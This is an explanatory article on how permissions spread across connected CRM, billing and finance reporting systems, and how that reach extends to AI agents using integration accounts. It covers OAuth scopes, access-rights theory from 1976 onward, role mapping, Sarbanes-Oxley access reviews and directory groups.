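# How permissions pass between connected business systems and reach AI agents

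## How access to CRM, billing and finance reporting systems is granted

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read or change which data. Each of a company's business systems keeps its own list of accounts and its own rules about what those accounts may do. Companies also connect these systems so that a record entered in one appears in another automatically, and each connection needs its own account and permissions. Some companies now give such accounts to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions in other systems.

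### The three systems

A customer relationship management system (CRM) stores a company's records of its customers, contacts and sales. Salespeople log their calls in it and move each prospective deal, usually called an opportunity, from stage to stage until the customer signs or declines. Their managers use the same records to forecast the quarter's sales.

The billing system covers what happens after a contract is signed. Workday's *Concept* page for its revenue software lists the usual contents: customer contracts, invoices, cash receipts, refunds, bad debts, and revenue recognition, which means deciding the period in which the company may count money as earned. Billing clerks and accountants do most of the work in this system.

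Finance reporting systems collect figures from the general ledger (the master record of a company's accounts) and other systems, and turn them into reports for analysts, department heads and executives. Microsoft's Power BI is a common example.

Firms connect their CRM, billing and finance reporting systems because a single sale passes through all of them. Chargebee, a billing software company, offers a link between the Salesforce CRM and its own revenue recognition product. When an opportunity reaches the "Closed Won" stage in Salesforce, the link automatically creates a sales order in the Chargebee product. Only a user with Chargebee's Admin role can set up the link. Oracle describes the later steps in its own software, where order management sends data to receivables for invoicing, receivables passes the billing data to revenue management, and the results reach the general ledger. These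 links save people from copying figures by hand, which is slow and prone to mistakes. They also mean that a salesperson who marks a deal as won starts a chain of entries that ends in the company's reported revenue. Accountants depend on sales orders but may not create them themselves, as SAP Press' *Order to Cash with SAP and Accounts Receivable* notes.

### Authentication, authorisation and roles

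A person must pass two separate checks to access a record. The first, authentication, establishes who is asking. The *Glossary* of NIST, the American standards agency, defines it as the process by which someone proves control of the authenticators tied to an account, such as a password or a security key. The second, authorisation, determines what that account may do. A billing clerk who enters the right password has authenticated, but the system must still check whether she is authorised to issue a refund.

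NIST's entry for *authorization* collects more than a dozen definitions from the agency's publications. Some refer to privileges that an account has received, while another refers to verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". In practice, a system can only compare the request with the permissions on record, so the check can pass even if those permissions differ from what anyone with authority decided.

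Administrators usually give permissions to groups of users rather than to each user separately. In an example from IDESG, an American identity standards body, members of the group "accounting" get read-only access to budget data. A role bundles the permissions that a job requires, so a "billing clerk" role might let its holder create invoices but not write off a debt. An entitlement is a single role, group membership or permission that an account holds in one system, though usage varies. Open Measure's *Entitlement (Dictionary Entry)* gives several definitions, some of them closer to an attribute of a person than to a permission. Salesforce calls its bundles of permissions "profiles" and "permission sets", and uses "role" to mean a position in a hierarchy.

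### Limits inside a system

Users who can open a system can rarely see everything in it. Salesforce (2017) compares its objects to database tables, its fields to columns and its records to rows, and says an administrator can restrict access to each. A field-level restriction might let a sales representative open a customer's record without seeing the credit limit on it, while a record-level restriction might show her only her own customers.

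Salesforce's *Overview of Data Security* advises administrators to set a strict company-wide default for access to records and then open exceptions. The role hierarchy gives people higher up access to every record owned by those below them. Sharing rules extend access to particular groups, and owners can share single records by hand. Because sharing rules and the role hierarchy only add access, an administrator has to combine all the rules to work out what a given salesperson can see.

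Power BI uses filters to restrict which rows a user can see. Microsoft's *Row-level security (RLS) with Power BI* gives the example of a role with the filter [Region] = "West", which shows a western sales manager only western figures. A filter can also match a column of email addresses against the signed-in user's address, so that one role can serve a whole sales force. Here too, roles are cumulative, so someone in both "Sales" and "Marketing" sees the data for both. Power BI restricts columns through a separate mechanism, object-level security, which an administrator might use to make salaries visible only to payroll staff.

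The row filters apply only to people with the Viewer role in a workspace, the shared folder where a team keeps its reports. They do not apply to Contributors, Members or Admins, who can edit the underlying data model.

### Integration accounts, tokens and agents

An integration account is a non-human account through which one system reads or writes data in another. Salesforce (2024) describes how to create one for an ERP application, the kind of suite in which companies keep orders, stock and accounts. The administrator creates a user restricted to program access, builds a permission set covering the data and operations that the ERP link needs, and assigns the permission set to the user. The ERP application then acts in Salesforce as that user, with the same access to data. The licence allows the account to be given any permission a system administrator could have but grants none by default,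 so the account's access depends on how carefully somebody builds the permission set, and often this is done without much care. In Salesforce's *Best Practices for Configuring Your Integration User*, an experienced administrator recalls asking vendors which permissions their product needed and being told several times to give it full administrator access. Most of the integrations worked without it. The same guide advises against running several integrations through one account, since each is then likely to have more access than it needs.

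OAuth tokens are the usual credential for such connections. In the older arrangement, a user gave an outside application her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists problems with this: the application had to store the password, it got far more access than it needed, and the user could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them. With OAuth, the application asks for access, the owner of the data approves, and an authorisation server issues an access token, a string that represents a particular extent and duration of access. The application presents the token with its requests, and the receiving system checks it. When a token expires, the application may be able to get another without asking the owner again, by presenting a second credential called a refresh token. Links between servers often use a variant called client credentials,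 in which the application presents its own identifier and secret and no person takes part. The ERP link in Salesforce's example works this way.

A token's scopes are the limits written into it. HubSpot, another CRM vendor, has separate scopes for viewing and changing company records. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues), the 2025 guidance that updates Hardt's standard, recommends that a token carry the minimum privileges for its purpose. It also recommends tying the token to particular servers and actions, and having the receiving server check both on every request. A scope generally names a kind of data, such as contacts or invoices. Which contacts or invoices the application gets depends on the account behind the token, so a broad scope can expose far more through an administrator's account than through one with limited access.

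AI agents connect by the same means. Agent.AI, a platform for building them, publishes an *OAuth Scopes Reference* that lists the scope required for each action an agent can take in HubSpot. Searching for deals, for example, requires the scope for reading deals. A conventional integration runs a routine that a programmer wrote in advance, such as copying the day's closed deals every night, and may never use most of its account's access. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, in response to requests in ordinary language, so it may use more of that access. According to Microsoft, its Copilot assistant and data agents follow the same row and column rules as the reports. But a rule that doesn't apply to an account also doesn't limit an agent using that account. Microsoft notes that Power BI's row filters don't apply to an application that connects as a service principal, its name for an application's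 own identity.

### Approved access and effective access

Any account has two kinds of reach, which can differ. Each can be described as a set of action-resource pairs, such as "read" with "invoice 1041".

- Approved access, A, is the set of pairs that someone with authority decided the account may have.
- Effective access, E, is the set of pairs that the account can in fact carry out, whether directly or through connected systems.
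- Unapproved reach, U, is what remains of E after removing everything in A: U = E − A.

Suppose a manager decides that an analyst may see sales figures for the western region. An administrator makes her a Viewer in Power BI with the western filter, and for those figures E equals A. A month later, a colleague who has the authority to let her edit a chart raises her to Contributor, meaning to do only that. The change stops the filter from applying, so she can now read every region's rows in that data model, and all the rows outside the west belong to U.

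An account's E can be larger than its A even if nobody changes a setting. Before the Spring 2024 release, Salesforce's standard profile for integration accounts had a known fault that gave them rights to create, read, change and delete records in custom objects, which are tables that a company adds for itself. An administrator who followed the instructions exactly could still end up with an account that had too much access.

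When approved access does not work, it tends to get fixed quickly because the person who lacks it complains. People have little reason to report access they never asked for and may not know they have, so U can go unnoticed for years.

Two other problems resemble U but call for different remedies. One is access that somebody approved but that exceeds what the job requires. Xero, an accounting package for small businesses, long offered a scope called accounting.transactions. According to Xero's developer documentation, it covered reading and writing bank transactions and credit notes as well as invoices. In a customer forum thread, *Create more granular accounting scopes*, one developer objects that building an in-house invoicing link meant exposing colleagues' salaries and the company's bank balances to every developer who maintained it. Another customer has resorted to asking users not to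 look at the sensitive parts. The excess access belongs to A because these companies knowingly granted it, as Xero offered nothing narrower.

Vendors can reduce that excess by splitting broad scopes into narrower ones, but this takes time. Under Xero's *Granular Scopes*, applications created since 2 March 2026 must use narrow scopes, and older ones have until September 2027 to switch. Existing tokens do not narrow automatically, and if a customer reauthorises an older application during the transition, the new scopes are added to the old ones. HubSpot began a similar change on 8 September 2026. The option recommended in HubSpot's *Update your app to granular scopes* selects new scopes that preserve an application's current access, so developers who want less access have to choose the custom option.

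The border between excess and U is not always sharp. An administrator who clicks through a consent screen without reading it has formally approved access to the bank transactions, but may not know it. It seems useful to count as approved whatever the approver could have learned from the request and the documentation of the system in front of them. By that test, Xero's broad scope falls inside A, while the faulty Salesforce profile's extra rights fell outside it, at least until Salesforce disclosed the fault. The strictest reading, which counts everything an entitlement leads to as approved, seems less useful because it makes U empty by definition and leaves the data just as exposed.

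The other problem is theft. A thief who copies a token can use the access it gives, including any U it can reach, but A and E stay the same. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend binding each token to a secret that only its proper holder knows, so that a stolen copy is useless. This protects well against thieves but does not reduce U, because the proper holder still has the unapproved reach.

Deciding who should have access gets harder once systems are connected. A CRM administrator approves the link to billing, a billing manager approves the feed into finance reporting, and a finance director approves an analyst's role in the reporting tool. Each may decide correctly about the system they know, but because nobody was asked to approve the combined access, the analyst may still be able to read customer records that none of the three had in mind.

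## 1976 to 2000: the theory of how access rights spread

Researchers began to study problems like the analyst's in the 1970s, when many users shared one large computer and could pass rights to each other. They wanted to know whether someone who grants a right can tell in advance where it will end up. By 2000, others had extended the question to separate systems, each with its own administrator. Most of the answers are mathematical, and they show which problems a computer can solve quickly and which no program can solve at all.

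### The safety problem

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, which is a user or a running program, and each column to an object, such as a file. Subjects have columns too, because one program may hold rights over another. Each cell lists the rights, such as "read", "write" or "own", that the row's subject has over the column's object.

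The matrix changes only through commands. A command can first check that certain cells contain certain rights. It then carries out a fixed series of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. In one example, a program called Sam creates a file called Data, and the command enters "own" in Sam's cell for that file. Another command lets an owner give others the right to read a file, and Sam uses it to let a program called Joe read Data.

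A command leaks a right if it can enter that right in a cell that lacked it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can lead to such a leak. Even a right that Sam deliberately gives Joe counts as a leak, so Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting Sam from the matrix before the test, along with any other subjects that Sam trusts not to pass the right on. The test then shows whether the right can spread without their help. The result depends on which subjects are trusted, and it is hard to trust an integration account that copies everything it can read into another system.

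One of their examples comes close to such an account. A subject with an "indirect" right over a second subject can read whatever the second can read. The command for this enters "read" in the first subject's cell and immediately deletes it. The matrix looks the same before and after, but in a real system the data would have moved in between. This is why the definition counts even a momentary entry as a leak.

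Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every protection system and starting matrix. They built a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each cell becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps them in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject for the cell being read also holds a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and state with new ones. When the machine runs past the end of the used tape, the command creates another subject. A particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians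 already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system either.

This leaves room for proving that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues are careful to say. They found one restricted class in which an algorithm always works, the "mono-operational" systems, where every command performs a single step. A command of this kind can't both create an object and enter rights for it, so creating more than one new subject never helps a leak along. Deletions never help either, because commands check only that rights are present, never that they are absent. The shortest route to a leak therefore consists almost entirely of entering rights, and its length m has a limit:

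m ≤ g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1

Here g is the number of different rights, and |S₀| and |O₀| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start, with subjects also counted as objects. With two rights, three subjects and five objects, the limit is 49 commands. An algorithm can try every sequence up to that length, though there are much faster methods for any given system.

If the commands are part of the input, the mono-operational case is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but no known method of finding one stays fast as the problem grows. Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the 1976 proof of this result. They also found an error in how the paper converts one version of the safety question into another. The undecidability proof doesn't rely on either flawed argument.

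Mono-operational systems are too simple to be very useful. Even Sam's command for creating a file needs two steps, one to create it and one to record the owner. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that, in the general case, safety remains undecidable even in systems that ban deletions and so only ever add rights. Banning the creation of anything new makes safety decidable, but the computation probably takes exponential time.

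### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that simple protection mechanisms may "interact in extremely complex ways", and that informal arguments for a system's security often miss this. Their approach, which became known as the take-grant model, was to fix a few rules in advance instead of allowing any command at all. It represents a system as a graph, with a point for each subject or object and an arrow for the rights that one holds over another. Subjects can change the graph in four ways:

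- **Take.** If s has the "take" right over o, and o has some right over p, then s can acquire that right over p.
- **Grant.** If s has the "grant" right over o, and s has some right over p, then s can give o that right over p.
- **Create.** A subject can make a new point and hold rights over it.
- **Remove.** A subject can give up rights that it holds.

Suppose Ann has the take right over Ben. She can acquire any right Ben has, and he can acquire any right she has if she cooperates. For example, Ben can get Ann's right to read the ledger by first creating a new object and holding the take and grant rights over it. Ann takes the grant right over the object from Ben and uses it to give the object her right to read the ledger. Ben then takes that right from the object. Similarly, if Ann has the grant right over Ben instead, she can acquire his rights if he cooperates.

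If the subjects cooperate, Ben can get the right to read the ledger if an unbroken chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects him to somebody who already has it. Passive objects such as files complicate the chain because they can't act, but a program can still check whether Ben can get the right. The check takes linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create new objects without limit.

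However, the model is less expressive than the access matrix, as the textbook *Access Control Systems* notes, and can describe far fewer rules. Someone with the grant right can pass on anything they hold, so the model cannot let a manager share sales figures but not salaries. It also assumes that everyone helps a right to spread, which makes it good at finding worst cases but poor at estimating what is likely. Later versions drop that assumption to determine what a subject could steal, and some track the movement of information as well as rights.

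Business software falls between the two models. Its rules are more varied than take and grant, but few products let users write arbitrary commands. Undecidability therefore seems unlikely to be what prevents companies from tracing their access paths.

### The confused deputy

Both models describe how rights pass from one holder to another. A program can also use a right it properly holds to do something for a person who lacks that right. The standard example is a "nearly true story" in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run.

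1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The same directory held BILL, the file of billing information.
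4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL. It could, because of the licence, so the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence, and it could not tell the operating system which authority it was using. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy. The code for the debugging output was correct when somebody wrote it, and became dangerous only when somebody else added the licence. To foresee the danger, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

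Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and staff might add more. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to put output there. Tymshare eventually let programs "switch hats", so that the compiler could open the debugging file using only the user's authority. This would have prevented the accident, but some programs soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

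His own remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have a capability for STAT and use it only for the statistics. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name, so the compiler would never look up a name under its own authority. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler.

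The compiler had what later writers call ambient authority, which applies to whatever a program does without the program having to select it. Integration accounts often have it too. If a billing link can read every customer record in the CRM, it can read whichever one a request names. The CRM checks only the integration account's permissions, even if the person who caused the request has none. Modern delegation tokens identify both the user and the program, partly to address this problem.

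Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system based on capabilities, so he was not neutral. But his argument doesn't rely much on his word, because anyone can follow the five steps and see that each check passes. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to their existing mechanisms suffered more from the combined drawbacks than they gained. That warning is hard for companies to act on, since one that buys its CRM from one vendor and its billing system from another can hardly rebuild both.

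### Secure interoperation

Gong and Qian (1993), in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, were the first of these researchers to treat the connection between systems as the problem. In their example, a corporation has just bought a research organisation. In the research organisation, Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but he can't read hers. In the corporation, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and can read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to give Charles access to Alice's project papers. But if someone also lets Bob into Diana's filing cabinet, he can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles.

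They state two principles for connecting systems:

- **Autonomy.** Any access that a system permitted before the connection must remain possible afterwards.
- **Security.** Any access that a system did not permit before the connection must remain impossible afterwards.

The model represents each system as a graph whose arrows mean "can access", and an access is legal if a path of arrows leads from one point to the other. Administrators then choose two sets of cross-system accesses, F to permit and R to forbid. R takes precedence where the two conflict. Any other new access that results from the connection is "permitted unless explicitly denied".

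A program can quickly check whether a given set of connections is secure. It works out everything each point can reach, first within its own system and then with the connections in place, and looks for new paths between two points of the same system. The number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of points, so the check runs in what computer scientists call polynomial time. A thousand points need about a billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

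Repair is harder. Removing every connection is always secure, but pointless. Finding the largest secure subset of the connections in F is NP-complete, even with very simple access rules. Connections can be harmless separately but harmful together, so the same fault may have several possible repairs, and keeping one connection may rule out two others. Gong and Qian (1996), in *Computational issues in secure interoperation*, also showed that no fast method can guarantee to come within a fixed number of connections of the best answer, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, and that the problem becomes undecidable in a general setting, much as the safety problem does.

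This probably matters less in practice than it sounds. A simple method is to add connections one at a time and leave out any that would cause a violation. It runs fast and produces a secure result, though perhaps not the one with the most connections, which few companies need. A finance director would rather keep the three links that the month-end close depends on than ten that nobody uses, but maximizing the number of connections would favor the ten.

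Their most encouraging result is that a tree, meaning a network with no loops, is secure if every connected pair of systems in it is secure. A central system connected to several others is one example. In such a network, administrators can check each new connection without looking at the rest. A ring can be insecure even if every connected pair in it is secure.

### Role translation and covert promotion

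Companies mostly connect roles, not individual people and files. *IRBAC 2000* (Kapadia, Al-Muhtadi and colleagues, 2000) proposed a way for one organisation to translate another's roles into its own, and it became the starting point for later work on role mapping. *Towards Role Mappings in Hybrid Cloud Environments* (Niedermeier and Wittges, 2024) gives the example of a company that sends staff to work on another company's project. The host maps the visitors' "working student" role to its own "intern" role. This mapping is transitive, so everyone senior to a working student also counts as at least an intern. The host also maps "consultant" to "developer" but makes that mapping non-transitive, so consultants count as developers while their managers still count as interns.

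When systems map roles to each other in both directions, someone can go out through one mapping and come back through another with a higher role than they started with. This is covert promotion, which Niedermeier and Wittges call cyclic inheritance. *Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies* (2005), by Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, gives an example with two county offices. A junior tax collection clerk in the treasurer's office receives the permissions of a property tax clerk in the county clerk's office. Property tax clerks, in turn, receive the permissions of a full tax collection clerk in the treasurer's office, so the junior clerk gains a full clerk's permissions without being promoted by the treasurer.

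The same two offices also break segregation of duties, the rule that no one person may perform every step of a sensitive transaction. The treasurer's office does not let anyone act as assessment clerk and billing clerk at once. But its tax collection manager can take on the billing role and also receives the assessment clerk's permissions through a manager in the other office. Shafiq and colleagues propose an optimisation method that resolves such conflicts by removing some of the mappings while preserving as much sharing as possible.

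### An example with three systems

Suppose system A has two roles, clerk and manager, and managers can do everything that clerks can. System B has a single role, b, and system C has a single role, c. The administrators set up three role mappings:

- Clerks in A receive role b in system B.
- Holders of b receive role c in system C.
- Holders of c receive the manager role in system A.

A clerk who follows all three mappings returns to A as a manager. Within A alone, no path leads from clerk to manager, so the mappings break the principle of security. The principle of autonomy still holds, because everybody keeps the access they had. Checking the systems in pairs would miss the fault, since no single mapping lets anyone return to the system they came from. Removing any one of the mappings breaks the loop and fixes the fault.

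Without the third mapping, clerks in A can still reach b, and through b they can reach c. Nobody gains anything new inside their own system, so both principles hold. The network is also a tree, so checking each pair guarantees that the whole is secure in Gong and Qian's sense. Yet nobody decided that clerks in A should have role c. One administrator approved b for clerks, and another approved c for holders of b, perhaps without knowing who those holders were.

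The definitions do not count this chain as a violation, because R is empty and new access between systems is permitted unless somebody has denied it. Shafiq and colleagues' definition of a role-assignment violation doesn't include the chain either, because that definition covers only people who reach a role in their own system that they should not have.

If C's administrator forbids the access by adding "clerk to c" to R, the chain still passes the check, because Gong and Qian define R as barring only direct connections, and this one is indirect. They acknowledge this at the end of the paper, and say that the check would be just as easy if R also covered indirect access. The chain would then be a violation, and someone would have to remove one of the two mappings.

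The clerks' access to c is therefore part of their effective access but not of their approved access, which puts it in U, the unapproved reach. Gong and Qian chose a permissive default to preserve as much sharing as possible between organisations that wanted to share. A company worried about U would want the opposite default, where every path from one system to another needs its own approval from end to end. A computer could check that about as quickly, but people would have to decide which paths to approve. Three systems with a hundred roles each have 60,000 possible pairings of a role in one system with a role in another, counting each direction separately. Only those with a path between them would need a decision, but in a well-connected company that could still be a lot.

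### Assumptions that companies rarely meet

All these methods need one complete and current statement of the rules. Harrison and colleagues start from the full matrix and every command that can change it. Gong and Qian start from every system's access list, plus F and R, and assume these stay fixed while the program runs its check. They suggest that an administrator with global responsibility, or a committee of the systems' own administrators, should choose F. Many companies have neither, and may not have assigned anyone to list the combinations they would refuse. Without such a list, R is empty and any one-way chain passes the check.

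A company that wrote everything down would still have to keep it up to date. Niedermeier and Wittges consider a single organisation that maps roles from a central system to many others, where one change to a user's central role can alter that person's permissions in every other system. They reviewed 48 papers on role mapping and found most of the work very theoretical. Only one paper offered a way to visualise mappings between systems, and none focused on monitoring them on a large scale. They searched only academic databases, so their review does not cover commercial products such as present-day graph tools.

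The models also treat access as yes or no, whereas real access often depends on row filters and token scopes. They must also include an arrow for every route that data can take. If an integration copies invoices into a reporting database every night, anyone who can open that database can read the invoices without a billing role, but a list of roles and role mappings would not include that route.

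## 2002 to 2015: central directories, role synchronisation and access reviews

In July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, which gave many companies a reason to record who could do what, at least in their finance systems. Companies had to show their auditors that they complied. The routines they adopted to do this shaped much of today's identity governance, meaning the processes and software an organisation uses to request, approve, record, review and remove access.

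### Internal control over financial reporting

An internal control is a procedure that makes errors or fraud less likely or easier to catch, such as having a second person approve every refund. Section 302 of the Act makes the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify, in each annual and quarterly report, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have recently evaluated them. Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the controls over financial reporting work. An outside auditor must attest to that assessment, though Congress has since exempted smaller companies and many newly listed ones.

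In 2005 the PCAOB, the board that the Act created to oversee auditors, noted that public companies had been legally required to maintain accounting controls for almost 30 years. The Act added a requirement that executives test these controls every year and sign the result.

The Act lists no specific controls for computer systems, so companies borrowed them from existing frameworks, especially a catalogue of IT controls called COBIT, as ISACA's *Identity and Access Management* (2011) explains. The IT Governance Institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004), to which several large audit firms contributed, picked out the parts of COBIT that affect financial reporting and suggested how to test them. For access, the tester samples new users and checks that management approved their access and that it matches what was approved. The tester also samples people who left the company,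 to check that they lost their access promptly, and current users, to check that their access suits their jobs. These tests compare effective access with approved access, much as the definitions of E and A do, but they look at each system's own user accounts.

The same guidance has a separate test for connections between systems, in which the tester checks that data sent from one system to another is complete, accurate and valid, for example by comparing record totals. This suits a law about financial reporting, since a lost batch of invoices would make the reported revenue wrong. But the test would not reveal that an analyst can read customer records nobody meant her to see, because her access does not make any figure wrong.

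### Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties, the rule that the two county offices' role mappings broke, also applies to sales. In the order-to-cash process, companies try to have different people handle steps such as creating a customer record, issuing a credit note and posting revenue. A credit note reduces or cancels what a customer owes.

Suppose one clerk can create customers, post sales and issue credit notes. In the last week of the quarter, she creates a fake customer and posts a large sale to it, which raises the company's reported revenue. A month later, she issues a credit note for the full amount, which cancels the debt before anyone asks why the customer has not paid.

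Taking away any one of the three permissions makes this harder. If she can't issue credit, the invoice stays unpaid until somebody in collections looks into it. If she can't create customers, she has to use a real one, who may complain about an invoice for goods that never arrived. If she can't post revenue, there is no false sale to hide. The IT Governance Institute's control objectives for sales similarly call for only valid changes to the customer file, invoices that relate to real shipments, and credit notes that relate to returns or other valid adjustments. The institute also warns that two people can get around such controls by acting together, and that a manager can override them.

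If somebody lists which entitlements conflict, software can check the rule by flagging any account that holds a forbidden combination. This is easy when all three permissions are in one system. When the CRM holds the customer file, the billing system issues credit notes and a third system posts revenue, the roles in any one of them look harmless. The software has to match each person's accounts across all three, and its list of conflicts has to include this combination.

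### The governance cycle at GitLab

*Finance Systems Access Requests*, published by the software company GitLab and last changed in 2024, details how its staff get access to finance systems. It covers eight systems, including NetSuite for accounting, Stripe for payments and two Zuora products for billing and revenue. The steps are similar to those of the COBIT control in *DSS05.04 Manage User Identity and Logical Access (3 of 4)*, a guide from the software vendor TIBCO: managers request access, the system's owner approves the request, and security staff carry it out.

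The request must name the exact role. If an employee asks for read-only access to NetSuite, the finance systems team asks her to confirm that she means the "Custom Auditor (read only)" role. For Stripe, she has to name the role and which of the company's Stripe accounts she needs. For Zuora Billing, she has to name a role in each of six modules.

The wording of an access request determines what the approval covers. If a manager approves "read-only access", an administrator still has to pick a role that seems to fit, and nobody with authority has approved that choice. In Adaptive Insights, a planning tool, users get access to "levels", which roughly match departments. GitLab warns its administrators that ticking the single checkbox for the corporate level gives access to everything, "which is unlikely what was intended".

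The employee's manager and the system's business owner then approve the request. The manager knows what the job involves, and the owner should know what the role allows. An earlier and fuller version of GitLab's *Access Management Policy* tells approvers to compare the requested access with the stated reason for it. If the access is too broad, they should reject the request and suggest something narrower, unless nothing narrower exists, in which case they should approve it so that the employee can do her work. They then knowingly approve excess access, as Xero's customers did when they had to accept broad scopes.

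Not every grant goes through both approvals. For ordinary systems, GitLab's *Access Requests (AR) Services* describes templates that give everyone in a job the same permissions. A manager approves the template once, and later hires receive the permissions without another decision. GitLab removed all applications that fall under Sarbanes-Oxley, the US financial reporting law, from these templates so that it could record an approval for each person.

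Next, an administrator provisions the access in the finance system and, where necessary, adds the employee to a matching group in the company's central directory. The administrator then attaches a timestamped screenshot of the employee's user record to the request. The screenshot proves that she received the role her manager and the business owner approved, but it doesn't show what access the directory group may give her in other systems.

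### How an access review runs

An access review is a periodic check in which a manager or system owner confirms or removes entitlements. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure* requires one every quarter for all users of applications covered by Sarbanes-Oxley. Less critical systems get one every year or less often.

1. Someone exports a list of the system's accounts, with evidence of when and how they produced it. The most useful fields are the account name, the user's name and email address, the permissions, the date of creation and the date of last use.
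2. Review software compares the list with the personnel records to find accounts that belong to people who have left.
3. The system owner, the users' managers or both decide whether each remaining user still needs the access. They have ten business days, with reminders that eventually go to the reviewer's own manager and then to the head of security.
4. If a reviewer flags some access, the user's manager has seven days to justify it. If the two can't agree, the user loses it.
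5. Someone confirms that each removal took place. Where the access was risky, a "lookback" checks whether the user did anything improper with it.

All of this must finish within the quarter. GitLab's earlier policy also bars reviewers from recertifying their own access. One example of when to do a lookback is an employee whose role in one system conflicts with her access in others. But all six fields on the list describe an account in the system under review, so reviewers have to rely on their own knowledge of the other systems to spot such a conflict.

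The decision falls to managers and owners because, according to the University of Pennsylvania's audit office, management is better placed than the IT department to judge whether someone still needs access. But managers and owners may struggle to understand the entitlements they review. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes large organisations where hundreds of reviewers face a six-figure number of authorisations, many with names that mean little to them. Ten experts surveyed for the paper estimated, on average, that 22.8% of access in medium and large organisations is excessive. In an earlier case study cited in the paper, reviewers revoked 1.2%. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is an average of guesses and the second comes from a single case, but even if the true rate of excess were much lower than 22.8%, revoking 1.2% would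 leave most of the excess access in place.

Reviewers also have a reason to be lenient, since colleagues complain about missing access but rarely about excess access. Better review interfaces help somewhat. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) compared a new interface with two commercial products in a test with 340 participants. The new interface made people more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but more accurate in only one of seven tasks and less accurate in another. Baumer and colleagues preselected answers for some of their 102 participants and found that this could save time and lead people to revoke more access. They concluded that better decisions overall would need more advanced methods.

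Companies also remove access between reviews. Under GitLab's earlier policy, administrators removed a leaver's access within five business days of the request, and when an employee changed jobs, the new manager checked their access. Doing this by hand in dozens of systems is slow and somebody is bound to forget one, which was a good reason to manage access from one place.

### Groups in a central directory

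A directory is a central database of an organisation's people and groups. Microsoft Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, is a common one. An administrator can put an employee in a group once, and each connected application can set her permissions based on that group. When she leaves, disabling her directory account can end her access to all of those applications.

People get into a group in three ways. The simplest is direct membership, where somebody adds a person by name.

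A group can also contain other groups, whose members then count as members of the outer group. This is nesting. If D(g) is the set of people somebody added to group g directly, and h₁ to hₖ are the groups inside it, the full membership M(g) is:

M(g) = D(g) ∪ M(h₁) ∪ … ∪ M(hₖ)

Suppose a group called Finance Reports contains five people and a second group, Revenue Operations. Revenue Operations contains 12 people and a third group, Sales Support, which contains 40 people. The owner of Finance Reports may see five names and one group on the screen, but 57 people have the group's access, assuming nobody is in two groups. The owner of Sales Support can give another person the same access by adding them to Sales Support, without asking anyone in finance.

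The third way is a rule, such as one that puts everyone whose department is "Finance" in a group and updates the group whenever the personnel records change. This works well for removal, because an employee who moves to marketing drops out of the group automatically. But whoever edits the department field also controls access, perhaps without knowing it. A personnel clerk might move a contractor into Finance because that department pays for him, and the directory would then give the contractor all the finance group's access.

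### SCIM

Applications need a way to learn about these changes. Early cloud services each had their own method, so a company that bought from ten vendors might need ten different links to its directory. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) replaced many of these with a common standard. *System for Cross-domain Identity Management* (Hunt, Grizzle and colleagues, 2015) defines a format for users and groups, with fields for roles, entitlements and department. The format can also mark a user's membership of a group as direct or indirect. The companion document by Hunt and colleagues defines the messages. The directory sends a POST request to create a user or group, PUT or PATCH to change one and DELETE to remove one.

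The standard deliberately leaves out what a group allows. What membership means depends on each receiving application, which interprets every message according to its own version of the format. SCIM also doesn't define a vocabulary for roles, so "manager" can mean one thing in billing and another in the CRM. This flexibility probably helped vendors adopt the standard, since none of them had to redesign their permissions. But a directory can also send a correct update while having no record of what the update will let someone do. Ten years later, Zollner and Vartak (2025) were still drafting an addition to the standard for role and entitlement fields. Their draft, *SCIM Roles and Entitlements Extension*, notes that the values an application accepts may differ even between two of its customers.

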